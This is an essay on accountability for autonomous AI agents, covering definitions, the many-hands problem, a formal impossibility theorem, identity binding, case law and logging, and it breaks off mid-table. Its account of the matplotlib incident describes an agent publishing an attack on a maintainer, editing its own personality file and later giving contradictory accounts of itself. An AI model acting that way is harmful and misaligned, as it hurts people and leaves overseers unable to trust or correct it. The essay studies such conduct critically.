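# Conditions for accountability when autonomous AI agents act

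## What an accountability relation is and what it needs

Accountability is the practice of answering to someone else for what one has done, and facing consequences if the answer is inadequate. A minister answers to parliament, and a surgeon to a disciplinary tribunal. A company whose heaters catch fire may have to answer to a court, a regulator and the press at once. Accountability has long been difficult to achieve in large organisations, where outsiders struggle to find the person whose decision mattered. AI agents, which are software systems that carry out long series of actions without a person approving each one, make it more difficult. An agent can harm someone through an act that nobody chose, and the person harmed may then find nobody who can explain it. Whether accountability breaks down altogether in such cases, as some conclude, depends on what it is and what it needs in order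 to work.

### Bovens's definition

Much of the research on accountability for algorithms takes its definition from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a way to establish whether the officials and agencies of the European Union were accountable. He thought the word was unfit for this purpose because it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", so he defined it narrowly. In his definition, an accountability relation holds between an actor, which has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which may demand that account, ask questions and pass judgment. The actor may face consequences. Either side can be a person or an organisation, and the forum need not be the actor's superior. A court, for example, has not delegated anything to the people who appear before it.

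Each part of the definition excludes something. Transparency alone does not qualify, since a firm can publish all its records without any particular body ever examining them. Prior consultation does not qualify either, because it lets people give their views but involves no justification, judgment or consequence. Control is broader than accountability, because a manager who gives orders or a government that sets financial incentives directs conduct without anyone having to explain anything. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what the actor has already done, though he adds that officials who expect questions often adjust their plans in advance.

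Scholars disagree over whether consequences belong in the definition. Some would limit it to reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction, even one the forum never uses, distinguishes an account from information the actor can offer or withhold as it likes. He deliberately chose the loose word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress for people without any formal power to punish, and a ruined reputation can hurt as much as a fine. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

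Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls this arrangement accountability as a mechanism and distinguishes it from accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an official or an organisation. The mechanism is what matters to someone demanding an answer, because whether a firm must answer to a forum need not depend on how conscientious the firm is.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun 2025) applies the definition to AI and reduces it to three abilities of the forum: to request information, to discuss it and to sanction. Its opening example is clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on their king in 1215. Under the clause, the barons elect twenty-five of their number, and any four of these can bring an offence before the king or his chief justice and claim immediate redress, backed by the threat of armed force. The clause provides strong sanctions but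 little discussion, since the four barons simply declare the offence. The king's chance to explain himself is Kun's addition.

Kun also diagrams the process as a series of states. Someone delegates a task to an AI system. A forum requests an explanation, receives a response, debates it and passes judgment. If the judgment is incomplete, the forum returns to asking questions. Once it is complete, a sanction follows, and then an update to the system, which most accounts leave out. Kun includes the update because he thinks the aim of accountability is to improve future conduct, and that reward and punishment are means to that end. He is blunter than Bovens about sanctions: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He also notes the narrower view of the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who holds that accountability includes sanctions only for refusing to answer or answering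 badly. On Lindberg's view, a firm that explains a harmful decision fully and candidly has met its accountability obligation, though it may have other obligations.

### Causation, moral responsibility and legal liability

People often run accountability together with three neighbouring ideas, and disputes about AI become hard to follow when they do.

A person can help cause an outcome without owing anyone an account of it. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, a survey of how different disciplines use the word "accountability", Cranefield and Oren (2026) repeat a joke case from the literature in which a bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers get talking and eventually marry. The passenger helped cause the marriage but owes nobody an account of it. A person can also owe an account of something they did not cause, as when a minister answers to parliament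 for what a junior official did without the minister's knowledge.

Even where causation matters, it may not settle who should be held accountable. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) discusses a crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software did not detect her correctly, the safety driver was not paying attention, and the manufacturer's emergency brake was off because it interfered with the autonomous driving. The safety driver is among those accountable if a causal diagram shows the driver acting directly on the car's path, but not if it shows the software alone steering. Data may rule out some diagrams, but usually more than one remains, and which of them people accept depends partly on what they already expect of a safety driver.

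Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) starts from the two conditions that philosophers since Aristotle have attached to it, which are that the person had control over the act and knew what they were doing. An actor may meet neither condition and still owe an account. The forum often finds out from the account whether the conditions held.

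Legal liability is a duty to pay or to suffer a penalty. It doesn't require anyone to give an explanation, as when an insurer settles a claim. A newspaper or a professional body can also extract a full explanation from someone who isn't legally liable. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, describe liability and moral responsibility as different social instruments, and think the law can close only part of the gap that autonomous systems open.

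### Agents, action chains and an invented case

Even before AI agents, algorithms were hard to fit into a model of accountability with one actor and one forum. Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, collected 242 articles published between 2008 and 2018, identified 93 as the core of the field and sorted their arguments by the parts of Bovens's definition. Her resulting definition, reproduced in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context*, refers to a "networked account". Decision makers, developers and users may all be actors, each accountable for their own design choices or use, at different stages of the system's life. Different forums, inside or outside an organisation, may ask them for a modular account, which covers one aspect of the system, or an integral account, which covers the whole. This is more realistic than a single actor facing a single judge.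 It also gives a harmed person more parties to turn to, though each can refer them to another.

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Giessler (2026), in *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, a talk for a seminar on accountability in AI, starts with a language model, which predicts text. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model handle problems that need several moves, and connecting it to tools, such as a database or an ordering system, lets it act, observe the result and act again. The sequence of actions between the instruction and the outcome is an action chain, and it may include actions by sub-agents that the first agent gives part of the work. The people or firms involved are the developer, who builds the model and sets its general behaviour and limits through training; the deployer (Giessler's word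 is operator), who puts the agent into service and writes its standing instructions; and the user, who gives it the task.

In this invented case, a retailer runs a purchasing agent, and a manager tells it to reduce late deliveries. The agent takes 140 actions in 12 minutes and uses a sub-agent run by another firm for part of the job. At action 31, the sub-agent wrongly attributes someone else's late deliveries to a small supplier. The purchasing agent keeps using the false record and cancels the supplier's contract at action 118. If the actions are evenly spaced, about seven and a half minutes pass between the error and the cancellation, and no person looks at either. The supplier learns of the cancellation two days later and asks why it happened.

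The manager is the user, and the retailer is the deployer. The model's developer may never have heard of the supplier. The firm behind the sub-agent may have a contract with the retailer but has none with the supplier. Nobody meant any harm, and the instruction was ordinary. The supplier is the affected party. It can act as the forum itself to the extent that it can demand an answer; otherwise it must find a court, a regulator or a trade body to demand one for it. Even this small case has the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one stands out as answerable.

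Coeckelbergh assumes that the agent itself cannot be the actor, because it lacks the freedom and awareness that responsibility requires, and he leaves the obligation with the people who develop and use it. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, treat an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose stated reasons an auditor can examine like an account, but they say explicitly that this is an auditing device and implies no legal personhood or moral guilt. Cranefield and Oren go further and want software agents that can give accounts, demand them and change their behaviour as a result. None of this helps the supplier much, because the purchasing agent might answer its question fluently but has no money and cannot promise on its own authority to restore the contract.

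### Four conditions and where they come from

Four things seem necessary for the supplier's question to have any effect. An identifiable person or organisation must have to take the question. Both sides need an explanation they can use, so that the supplier can check and dispute it and the retailer can act on what it learns. There must be enough time for a question and a response. Finally, the answerable party must have something to lose, as the supplier plainly does.

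Giessler presented these four conditions together in the seminar talk, in slightly different words. The slides credit the set to Coeckelbergh and, separately, the need for mutual vulnerability to Vallor and Vierkant. The list is a synthesis, and the whole of it should not be attributed to any one of these philosophers. Coeckelbergh holds that those who build or use AI must be answerable to the people it affects. He also raises the worry about time, remarking that in some very fast automation the question "Why?" "always comes too late". The condition of mutual vulnerability comes from Vallor and Vierkant. Bovens could also be a source for the need for a party to confront and for a usable explanation, since his definition requires an actor and a forum that can put questions to it.

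The conditions of time and mutual exposure fit Bovens's definition less well. He treats accountability as retrospective, so a gap of two days between an act and a question is not a defect in itself, and courts routinely take years. Delay becomes a problem if the account serves a purpose that requires an answer before the damage is complete. Bovens requires only that the actor may face consequences, so a fine that a large retailer barely notices would satisfy the wording of his definition. Vallor and Vierkant want each party to be vulnerable to the other. It is debatable whether an accountability relation needs that much or whether a large enough fine would do.

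According to the slide, autonomous agents "dismantle all four conditions simultaneously". Part of its brief argument concerns the agent alone, which cannot receive a moral claim and is exposed to nothing. That seems true of present systems, but it counts against accountability only if the agent is supposed to be the actor, and for Coeckelbergh it never is. The more serious part of the argument is that developers, deployers and users are too remote for anyone to confront, that the hierarchy protects each of them from loss, and that action chains contain no moment at which anyone could pause and respond. These claims are about how firms build and run agents, so they may be true of one deployment and false of another, and a firm or a law could change some of the arrangements they describe. In the invented case, for example, the retailer is not remote, because the supplier has a contract with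 it and knows its address.

### What accountability is for

The conditions for accountability depend on its purpose, and it has more than one. Bovens finds three main purposes in the writing on public bodies: letting citizens control those who govern, preventing concentrations of power and making organisations learn. He adds two indirect effects, legitimacy and catharsis. He uses catharsis to mean that a public reckoning gives victims a place to voice their grievances and the accused a place to justify or excuse themselves. Cranefield and Oren list remedies from work on public services: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, paying compensation and guaranteeing that it will not happen again.

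For private firms and their agents, these reduce to about five purposes. For the supplier, redress means getting the contract back or being paid for the lost orders. Deterrence gives the retailer, and the firm behind the sub-agent, a reason to check records before anyone complains. Learning means finding out how the late deliveries were recorded on the wrong account, which matters to every other supplier in the database. Moral recognition, which is harder to value in money, means that somebody at the retailer acknowledges that the supplier delivered on time and was wronged. Limits on power matter because a large buyer that can drop small suppliers based on records they never see can treat them more or less as it likes.

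An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Bovens thinks that the EU's independent agencies do better at preventing abuse than at democratic control, since courts, an ombudsman and an anti-fraud office increasingly watch them but their link to elected bodies is very indirect. The case that Kun presents as accountable AI done well is similarly uneven. In 2020 outside researchers audited pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants. They checked, among other things, whether it correctly tested its models against a rule from US employment guidelines, under which no group's selection rate may fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's. The company helped the auditors with its code and had 30 days to fix any problems before they published. It passed. The arrangement was good for learning and fair for deterrence, but it offered little redress, because the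 auditors examined the system and had no mandate to reconsider any applicant's rejection, and Kun notes that the process skipped the debate stage.

More accountability is not always better. Bovens warns that very strict control can turn agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies, and Cranefield and Oren cite older work suggesting that people who expect to answer for their decisions become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. A retailer that had to justify every purchase to every supplier would probably make worse decisions, or at least slower ones.

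We can therefore test each of the four conditions by removing it, keeping the others intact as far as possible, and asking which of the five purposes fail. If all five fail, the condition is necessary for accountability as such. If only some fail, it is necessary for those, and a law or technical measure that cannot restore the condition may still preserve the others. The test is rough because conditions come in degrees and removing one often weakens another. For example, a firm that stands to lose nothing has less reason to explain itself.

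Compensation is possible without a full explanation of an error, though it still requires some facts. Strict liability is the legal rule that makes a party pay for certain harms whether or not it was at fault. The claimant must still show the harm and its link to the defendant's product or activity. Suppose a statute made any buyer who cancels a contract because of a false delivery record pay for the supplier's losses. The supplier would have to show that the record was false, for which its own delivery notes might be enough, that the cancellation was based on it, and how much money it lost. It would not have to learn that the error arose at action 31, in whose software it arose, or why the sub-agent made it. The rule would also preserve some deterrence, because the retailer, as the buyer, would pay for such errors and so have a reason to look for their source.

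The other purposes are served less well. Nothing obliges the retailer to share what it finds, and if payouts are rare it may prefer paying to investigating, so learning depends on luck. The retailer's power is limited only by what it must pay for using it. Recognition seems to be missing entirely. Vallor and Vierkant imagine an autonomous vehicle that drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, and they argue that a corporate fine, with no one blamed, would satisfy neither the victims nor society's sense of justice. That is plausible for deaths but less obvious for a lost contract, where a business might be satisfied with the money.

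Much more accountability is lost when the explanation is removed and strict liability does not replace it. Kun describes how Houston's school district used a private company's algorithm to score teachers by their students' progress on standardised tests, and relied on the scores in decisions ranging from merit pay to dismissal. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software reached a score. It took the teachers about a decade to win in court and end the practice. Their position closely resembles the supplier's. An outside firm's software judged someone's performance, and the body that acted on the judgment could not have explained it even if it had wanted to. Teachers with bad scores could not properly dispute them or tell how to improve, while the district kept its power to dismiss them.

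The pattern is different without mutual exposure. Cranefield and Oren imagine an earthquake relief effort in which a supply robot arrives hours late because it ran into a hazard missing from its map. When a human operator questions it, the robot replies that its rules allowed a special mapping flight only if the map was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator cuts the threshold to an hour and sends a drone with the supplies. The robot had nothing to lose, but the questioning worked because the operator could get a straight answer and had the authority to change the rule. Learning apparently doesn't require an exposed actor when the forum has that kind of control. The supplier has no such control over the retailer's agent. And the wounded, whose condition worsened while they waited, could not get compensation from a robot.

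## A party who can be confronted

A person with a grievance about an AI agent needs a party to take it to, and must be able to find out who that party is and reach them. The party must be obliged to reply to questions. It also needs the authority to answer, which includes access to the facts and the power to put things right. A call-centre clerk is easy to reach, but one who cannot see why the bank closed an account, and cannot reopen it, can only pass the complaint on.

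The condition can fail because nobody can trace the person behind an act. It can also fail when everyone involved is known but each can blame the others, which is called the problem of many hands. Or it can fail because an organisation names a responsible person who never had any power over what happened. A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. For example, a register of agents could identify an anonymous deployer, but it would not give an overruled compliance officer any authority.

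### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an AI agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, attacking Scott Shambaugh and accusing him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and the agent had submitted a change to the code through an account called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of posts about the incident, that he rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new contributions and because he had set the task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system that lets people run AI agents on their own computers.

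Shambaugh could see what the agent did on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, but not who ran it. A later post in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* series uses the public activity data to show that the agent worked for 59 hours straight and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh asked whoever was running it to come forward, anonymously if they liked. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

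The deployer wrote to him anonymously after six days. According to the fourth post, preserved in the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the deployer described the agent as a social experiment. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the deployer usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they had responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The agent could edit the text file that set its personality, so the deployer did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared there.

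None of this is verifiable. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the deployer ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that there was no agent and a person wrote it. The deployer had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

Shambaugh received an explanation, and after he asked the deployer to shut the agent down, its GitHub account became inactive. But the deployer chose whether and when to reply and how much to reveal, and never explained why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack. Even after the deployer came forward, Shambaugh did not know whom to name in a legal claim.

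He had a very different experience with the news site Ars Technica, whose article about the incident contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. After he publicly asked for a correction, the site withdrew the article and admitted what had happened, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and they knew whom to be angry with. In both cases, AI-generated text about Shambaugh seems to have been published without an adequate check, but he got a better response from Ars Technica because the site has named staff and readers it wants to keep.

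### Many hands, and people without power

If the deployer had given a name on the first day, Shambaugh might still have faced an argument about who was at fault. The deployer could have pointed to the companies whose models wrote the text, or to the people who wrote OpenClaw's default personality file, which tells an agent that it is "becoming someone". *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) counts five layers in OpenClaw's supply chain, including developers, deployers, plugin authors and platforms. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability throughout.

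In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum listed the problem of many hands among four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were treating software bugs as nobody's fault, using the computer as a scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish several forms of the problem. Inside one firm, several teams and levels of management may share a decision. Between firms, records stop at each contract boundary, and firms can shift blame across it. One engineer they interviewed compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier for a faulty part. Agents add what Nguyen and colleagues call recursive diffusion, in which an agent starts sub-agents that may start others, so the list of contributors grows as the work proceeds. Finally, a company with enough market power can set the terms on which everyone else takes the blame.

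When responsibility is diffused within a firm, the firm can decide in advance who answers for the agent. Several firms can do the same by contract, but the contract binds only those that signed it, and the person harmed usually hasn't. Recursive diffusion is harder to resolve, but a claim can still succeed if whoever starts the first agent answers for everything that agent sets in motion.

Naming one person can create a different failure, which Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility, where the person holds the title but lacks the authority to intervene. Madeleine Elish describes a related pattern, the moral crumple zone, in which the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. If an employee must approve hundreds of an agent's actions an hour and cannot change its settings, questioning them would achieve almost nothing, even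 though they would be easy to find.

### Can effort remove the obstacles?

Nguyen and colleagues go further than most writers on these barriers, arguing that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, nobody can achieve accountability "regardless of effort". They searched one academic database, which returned 472 papers, and kept 15 after screening those and following citations. They then reanalysed 27 interviews they had conducted with AI professionals for a broader project (13 technical, seven legal and seven working on social aspects of AI). They drew 20 conditions of unaccountability from the papers and interviews and turned each into a diagnostic question.

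Finally, they applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis. They detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The three they did not detect were people deferring to the machine's judgment, people claiming that AI is too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

That count sounds worse than it is. Three of the 17 items are that the agent is not a legal person, is not a natural person and cannot understand consequences. These would apply to any AI agent, however well its deployer governed it. Another is that the project's documentation does not examine whether an AI system can be sanctioned, which is much less serious than an untraceable deployer. The authors also acknowledge that OpenClaw is an extreme case. Their list is useful for finding weak points in a deployment, but the total does not measure how unaccountable the deployment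 is.

The phrase "regardless of effort" means less than it appears to. The paper says that no effort succeeds while the configuration persists, and that the depth of change needed varies. But most people would count changing the configuration as effort. If OpenClaw's agents had to carry a traceable identity, or if GitHub required one, the arrangement that hid Shambaugh's attacker would be gone.

Later in the paper they place the conditions on a continuum. Existing measures can fix diffusion inside a firm. Most other conditions would need new rules or different incentives, which are possible but contested. Accountability becomes conceptually unachievable only at the far end, because no candidate has the capacities it requires. Their example is that an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. Even there, they say, a law can assign liability to people regardless of fault, or restrict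 the deployment. One interviewee, a computer scientist, compared this to a dog bite, where the victim sues the owner.

### A theorem about sharing responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove mathematically that accountability becomes impossible once agents are autonomous enough. They model people and AI agents as a network, with an arrow wherever one member influences another. Each member receives a share of responsibility for each type of outcome, and the shares must have four properties:

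- Attributability: a member has a share only if its action had a causal effect on the outcome.
- Foreseeability Bound: a member's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given what the member did and knew.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to one.

They score an agent's autonomy from zero to one by multiplying the portion of its beliefs that its human supervisor's beliefs do not reveal by how often it acts outside what the supervisor would approve. They assume that each AI agent's behaviour mixes a policy aligned with its supervisor and a policy of its own, that a member can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if its action affects that outcome, and that feedback between members settles to a single stable result. Under these assumptions, the theorem applies to networks with at least one loop of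 influence that runs through both a human and an AI agent.

The proof takes the smallest such loop, with *n* members. According to the paper, some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by Attributability nobody else can have a share. Every member has to predict what at least one autonomous agent will do. If *A* is the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in such loops, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). Completeness requires them to add up to one, which is impossible once *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

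For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. The paper's hypothetical trading system has a score of 0.621, so its shares can add up to as much as 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If the score rises to 0.7, the maximum falls to 0.9 and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The same calculation on 3,000 randomly generated networks found no exceptions, though the paper says that this tests only the model's consistency and not its fit to real systems.

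Although the paper calls its target "single-locus" accountability, it allows shares of responsibility to be spread over every human and every agent. A rule that divides blame among many people according to what each could foresee would therefore fail in the same way. Joint and several liability avoids this failure because an injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of several defendants, so the shares each could owe need not add up to one. Assigned liability also avoids it because it drops the Foreseeability Bound. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence that it had no way to predict.

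Tibebu and Shemtaga accept much of this. They treat joint and several liability as a precedent for what should replace individual shares, and they say the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They also say that transparency cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. But they define an agent as less autonomous when its beliefs become more visible to its supervisor, so transparency does help, and the help appears in their model as a reduction in autonomy.

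The model itself is open to doubt. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. The shooter could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so the Foreseeability Bound caps the shooter's share of responsibility at one-sixth. Nobody else contributed, so the other five-sixths is assigned to nobody, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. The claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold avoids such cases only by requiring that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least one.

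The inference from hidden beliefs to poor foresight is also weak. A person may know nothing about what an agent will do next and still be nearly certain of the result. A retailer whose agent cancels thousands of contracts a year based on error-prone records can be confident that it will wrong some supplier, even if it can't predict which one. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the final bound omits it. It is also unclear whether outcomes depend only on the members of a loop, since whoever configured the agents may be outside the loop and still affect everything in it.

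The theorem does not apply to the invented purchasing agent, because no person reviewed anything during its 12 minutes of work and so there was no loop between a human and an agent. Oddly, the paper's reasoning implies that such a system is governable at any level of autonomy, even though it is the kind of case that worries people most.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The theorem formally develops an argument that Andreas Matthias made in 2004. As Tibebu and Shemtaga summarise him, machines that learn create a responsibility gap because nobody can, even in principle, predict what they will do. If people are responsible only for what they could foresee and control, then no human is responsible for some harms, and the machine cannot be responsible either.

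The argument is most persuasive when nobody has been careless. If the deployer in the matplotlib case had tested the agent for months, written it a courteous personality and read its posts every evening, blaming the deployer for the attack would have seemed unfair. The attack would still have damaged Shambaugh's reputation just as much.

One reply is that many people are responsible in such cases. Responsibility rarely requires foreseeing the particular act. A person who lets an unpredictable dog off its lead can't predict whom it will bite, and that is a reason to keep it on the lead. On this view, unpredictability doesn't excuse the people who built an agent, offered it to the public or deployed it, because they knew it was unpredictable when they acted. The real deployer fits this description well, having told the agent to reply without asking and left it running after the attack. The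 practical difficulty is then dividing responsibility among many people, which is again the problem of many hands.

Another reply is that the only gap is in control. Some harms are nobody's fault, as when a careful driver hits a child who runs into the road, and nobody thinks this shows a flaw in the idea of responsibility. But it would be wrong to run a machine with less control than its risks call for, and the people who chose that level of control may or may not be able to justify it. This reply handles the case of the careful deployer better than the appeal to abundance does, because it does not require finding blame where there may be none.

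Tibebu and Shemtaga cite Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. This distinction narrows the dispute. Matthias may well be right that nobody is culpable for some harms, but someone may still owe an explanation, because a law or a contract can appoint someone to give one.

Public attitudes could still weaken the demand that a human answer for what an agent does. Tibebu and Shemtaga report 2025 work by H. Noh, which found that lay people readily attribute moral agency to AI systems while denying that they are conscious, and that people spread responsibility across humans and machines. Nguyen and colleagues see something similar in the commenters who sided with the agent against Shambaugh, and treat it as a sign that accountability had shifted onto the agent. That inference seems weak,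 because agreeing with an agent's complaint is different from holding the agent responsible for making it, and many of those commenters had seen only the agent's version of events.

### Tying an agent to a person

If the main obstacle is that nobody knows who runs an agent, the obvious remedy is identity binding, which reliably links an agent's actions to a specific person or organisation recognised in law. The legal article *How to Count AIs* calls this "thin identification" and explains that it is difficult because AI systems have no bodies and can copy, split and merge, and because what looks like one agent is often several instances running on different models.

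*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in China that is meant to provide such a link. Several of its authors work for bodies that operate parts of the system. The paper predates the system's public launch, which was expected in the third quarter of 2026, and reports no results from its use.

The system needs two links. One runs from the action to the agent, and the other from the agent to the person or company behind it. It works roughly as follows:

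1. A person proves their identity once, through a service that the Ministry of Public Security runs.
2. For each agent, the person registers a public key, the openly shared half of a cryptographic pair, and accepts a digital credential that links the agent to them under a pseudonym. Sub-agents that use the same tool server as their parent inherit the link.
3. The agent signs its calls to online services that demand accountability, which leaves a record of which agent made each call.
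4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority obtains the pseudonym's link to the agent from one government body, the State Information Center, and the verified identity from the ministry. It then puts the two together.

Neither body alone can identify the person, and the businesses that deal with the agent never learn who that person is. He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding. They acknowledge its limits, mainly that the separation depends on organisation and law rather than mathematics, so a state that can compel both bodies can identify anyone it chooses.

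The matplotlib case shows why both links matter. GitHub's public record tied the posts and the code to one account, but Shambaugh had no link from that account to a person. A system like the Chinese one might have supplied that link, but only if GitHub had required signed calls, because services that don't require them may accept calls that carry no identity. Shambaugh would also have needed a legal authority to take up his complaint, and an authority seems unlikely to do that for every hostile blog post. He wants rules on agent identification, ownership and deployer liability that platforms would have a duty to enforce.

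He and colleagues argue that accountability has legal force only if there is a path from an agent's action to a legal person. Watching an agent closely, publishing its reputation or restricting what it can do may all help, but none of these gives an injured party a defendant. They are right, but the path can end at the wrong person, a problem they call the straw principal. Someone who wants to run an agent without answering for it might pay a student to register it, or set up a company with one director and no staff. The register would then show the student's or the company's name. The student could receive a claim but would probably know nothing about what the agent did and have no power over it.

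Identity binding therefore helps people find the registered person but doesn't give that person authority over the agent. Rules could help by requiring the registered person to hold the agent's permissions, or by making whoever really controls the agent liable as well. Either rule would need evidence of who gave the instructions, which depends on records that nobody can alter undetected.

### Making someone answer by law

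Courts can identify a party to answer for an AI system's actions without settling who was to blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024, a passenger had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal in British Columbia took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

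The case was a small claim before a tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, the passenger did not have to work out who had built the chatbot or why it had made the mistake. He dealt with one company, which could look for the cause and argue with its suppliers afterwards.

Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, ask whether a developer, deployer or user can escape responsibility by pointing to an agent's autonomy. Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

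The law stops defendants from blaming the agent but creates no new liability. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was more at fault, so the problem of many hands remains in court. The law would also have been little help to Shambaugh at first, because it governs what defendants may argue once somebody has found them.

Singapore has relied on guidance. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga's summary, its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in 2026, recommends limiting risk through design, making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls and enabling users to take responsibility. A firm that followed this advice would probably have someone ready to answer before anything went wrong, but guidance does not give an outsider a claim against a firm that ignores it.

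### Could the agent be the party?

An agent is often easier to reach than its deployer, as Shambaugh discovered. Cranefield and Oren want to make use of this. The agents they propose would give and demand accounts, work out their obligations, and decide in advance what information to keep. An agent designed to avoid sanctions might put more effort into goals it must answer for, and could point out circumstances beyond its control. The proposal is a research programme mainly about how agents function within a system, so Cranefield and Oren don't claim that an agent can compensate anyone.

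The matplotlib agent was a poor example of a party who can be confronted, though nobody designed it to be one. It published an apology and then kept submitting code to other projects. In a later comment that appears on The Shamblog, it disputed that its deployer was responsible, arguing that a deployer cannot discipline an agent the way a manager disciplines a subordinate. It claimed that its deployer had given it guidance, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself the guidance. Shambaugh thought the comment confused and gave it little weight. Anyone relying on the agent's account could not have told which version was true.

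A law could go further and make agents legal persons. Nguyen and colleagues reject this because agents lack the capacities that accountability requires, but they don't separate the capacities an agent itself lacks, such as feeling remorse, from those the law could give it, such as being able to face a lawsuit. Legislatures have long allowed people to sue companies, which feel nothing either. They also compare being accountable to being a company director, a status that exists only because an institution's rules create it.

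The better objection is that an agent with legal personality may have nobody behind it to answer a claim. A company can answer one because it has directors who can investigate and decide, and usually some money. An agent with neither would be a straw principal that its deployer could create in minutes. If the law required the agent to have a human representative and funds, the affected party would in practice be confronting the representative. The agent might still help by supplying information, provided that someone else is responsible for its accuracy.

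### The supplier's claim

The supplier in the invented case starts in a much better position than Shambaugh did. It already knows the retailer, which can restore the contract, and the agent's 140 actions do not make the retailer harder to find.

The problem of many hands is a greater threat. The retailer may blame the firm behind the sub-agent, which may blame its data source, and the supplier has no contract with either. The supplier's best course is to hold the retailer responsible for the cancellation and leave the retailer to pursue the others. The retailer chose the sub-agent's firm, has a contract with it and can demand its records. If a court treats the cancellation as the retailer's own act, as the tribunal treated the chatbot's advice as Air Canada's, the supplier can bring its claim without knowing that a sub-agent was involved.

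The retailer might instead send the supplier to the manager who told the agent to reduce late deliveries. But a manager who cannot see the delivery record or reverse a cancellation has no power to resolve the supplier's complaint. The retailer can avoid this without new technology by making someone responsible for answering the supplier who can suspend the agent, obtain the sub-agent's records and reinstate a contract.

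The supplier would be worse off selling through an online marketplace to buyers who used agents under invented names. It would then need identity binding, or a marketplace willing to answer for its buyers. Even with a well-known retailer, the contract might let either side cancel at any time without giving a reason. The supplier could then find the person with the power to help and still have no claim that obliged that person to reply.

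## What logs can and cannot establish

The retailer can't tell the supplier what went wrong unless its software kept a log, which is a record, made while the agent runs, of its inputs, actions, permissions and results. Engineers mostly use logs to fix faults. To hold someone accountable, an outsider must also be able to trace the harm to the action that caused it and have some reason to trust the log.

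### Two records from the supplier's case

In the invented case, the retailer's purchasing agent cancelled the supplier's contract at action 118 because a sub-agent had made an error at action 31. Suppose the supplier has account number 4417, the purchasing agent started work at nine o'clock, and both firms logged every action. The two records might look like this:

| Field | Record 31 | Record 118 |
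|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Sub-agent, run by the data firm | Purchasing agent, run by the retailer |
| Under whose authority | Purchasing agent's request for delivery histories | Manager's instruction to reduce late deliveries, with permission to cancel small contracts |
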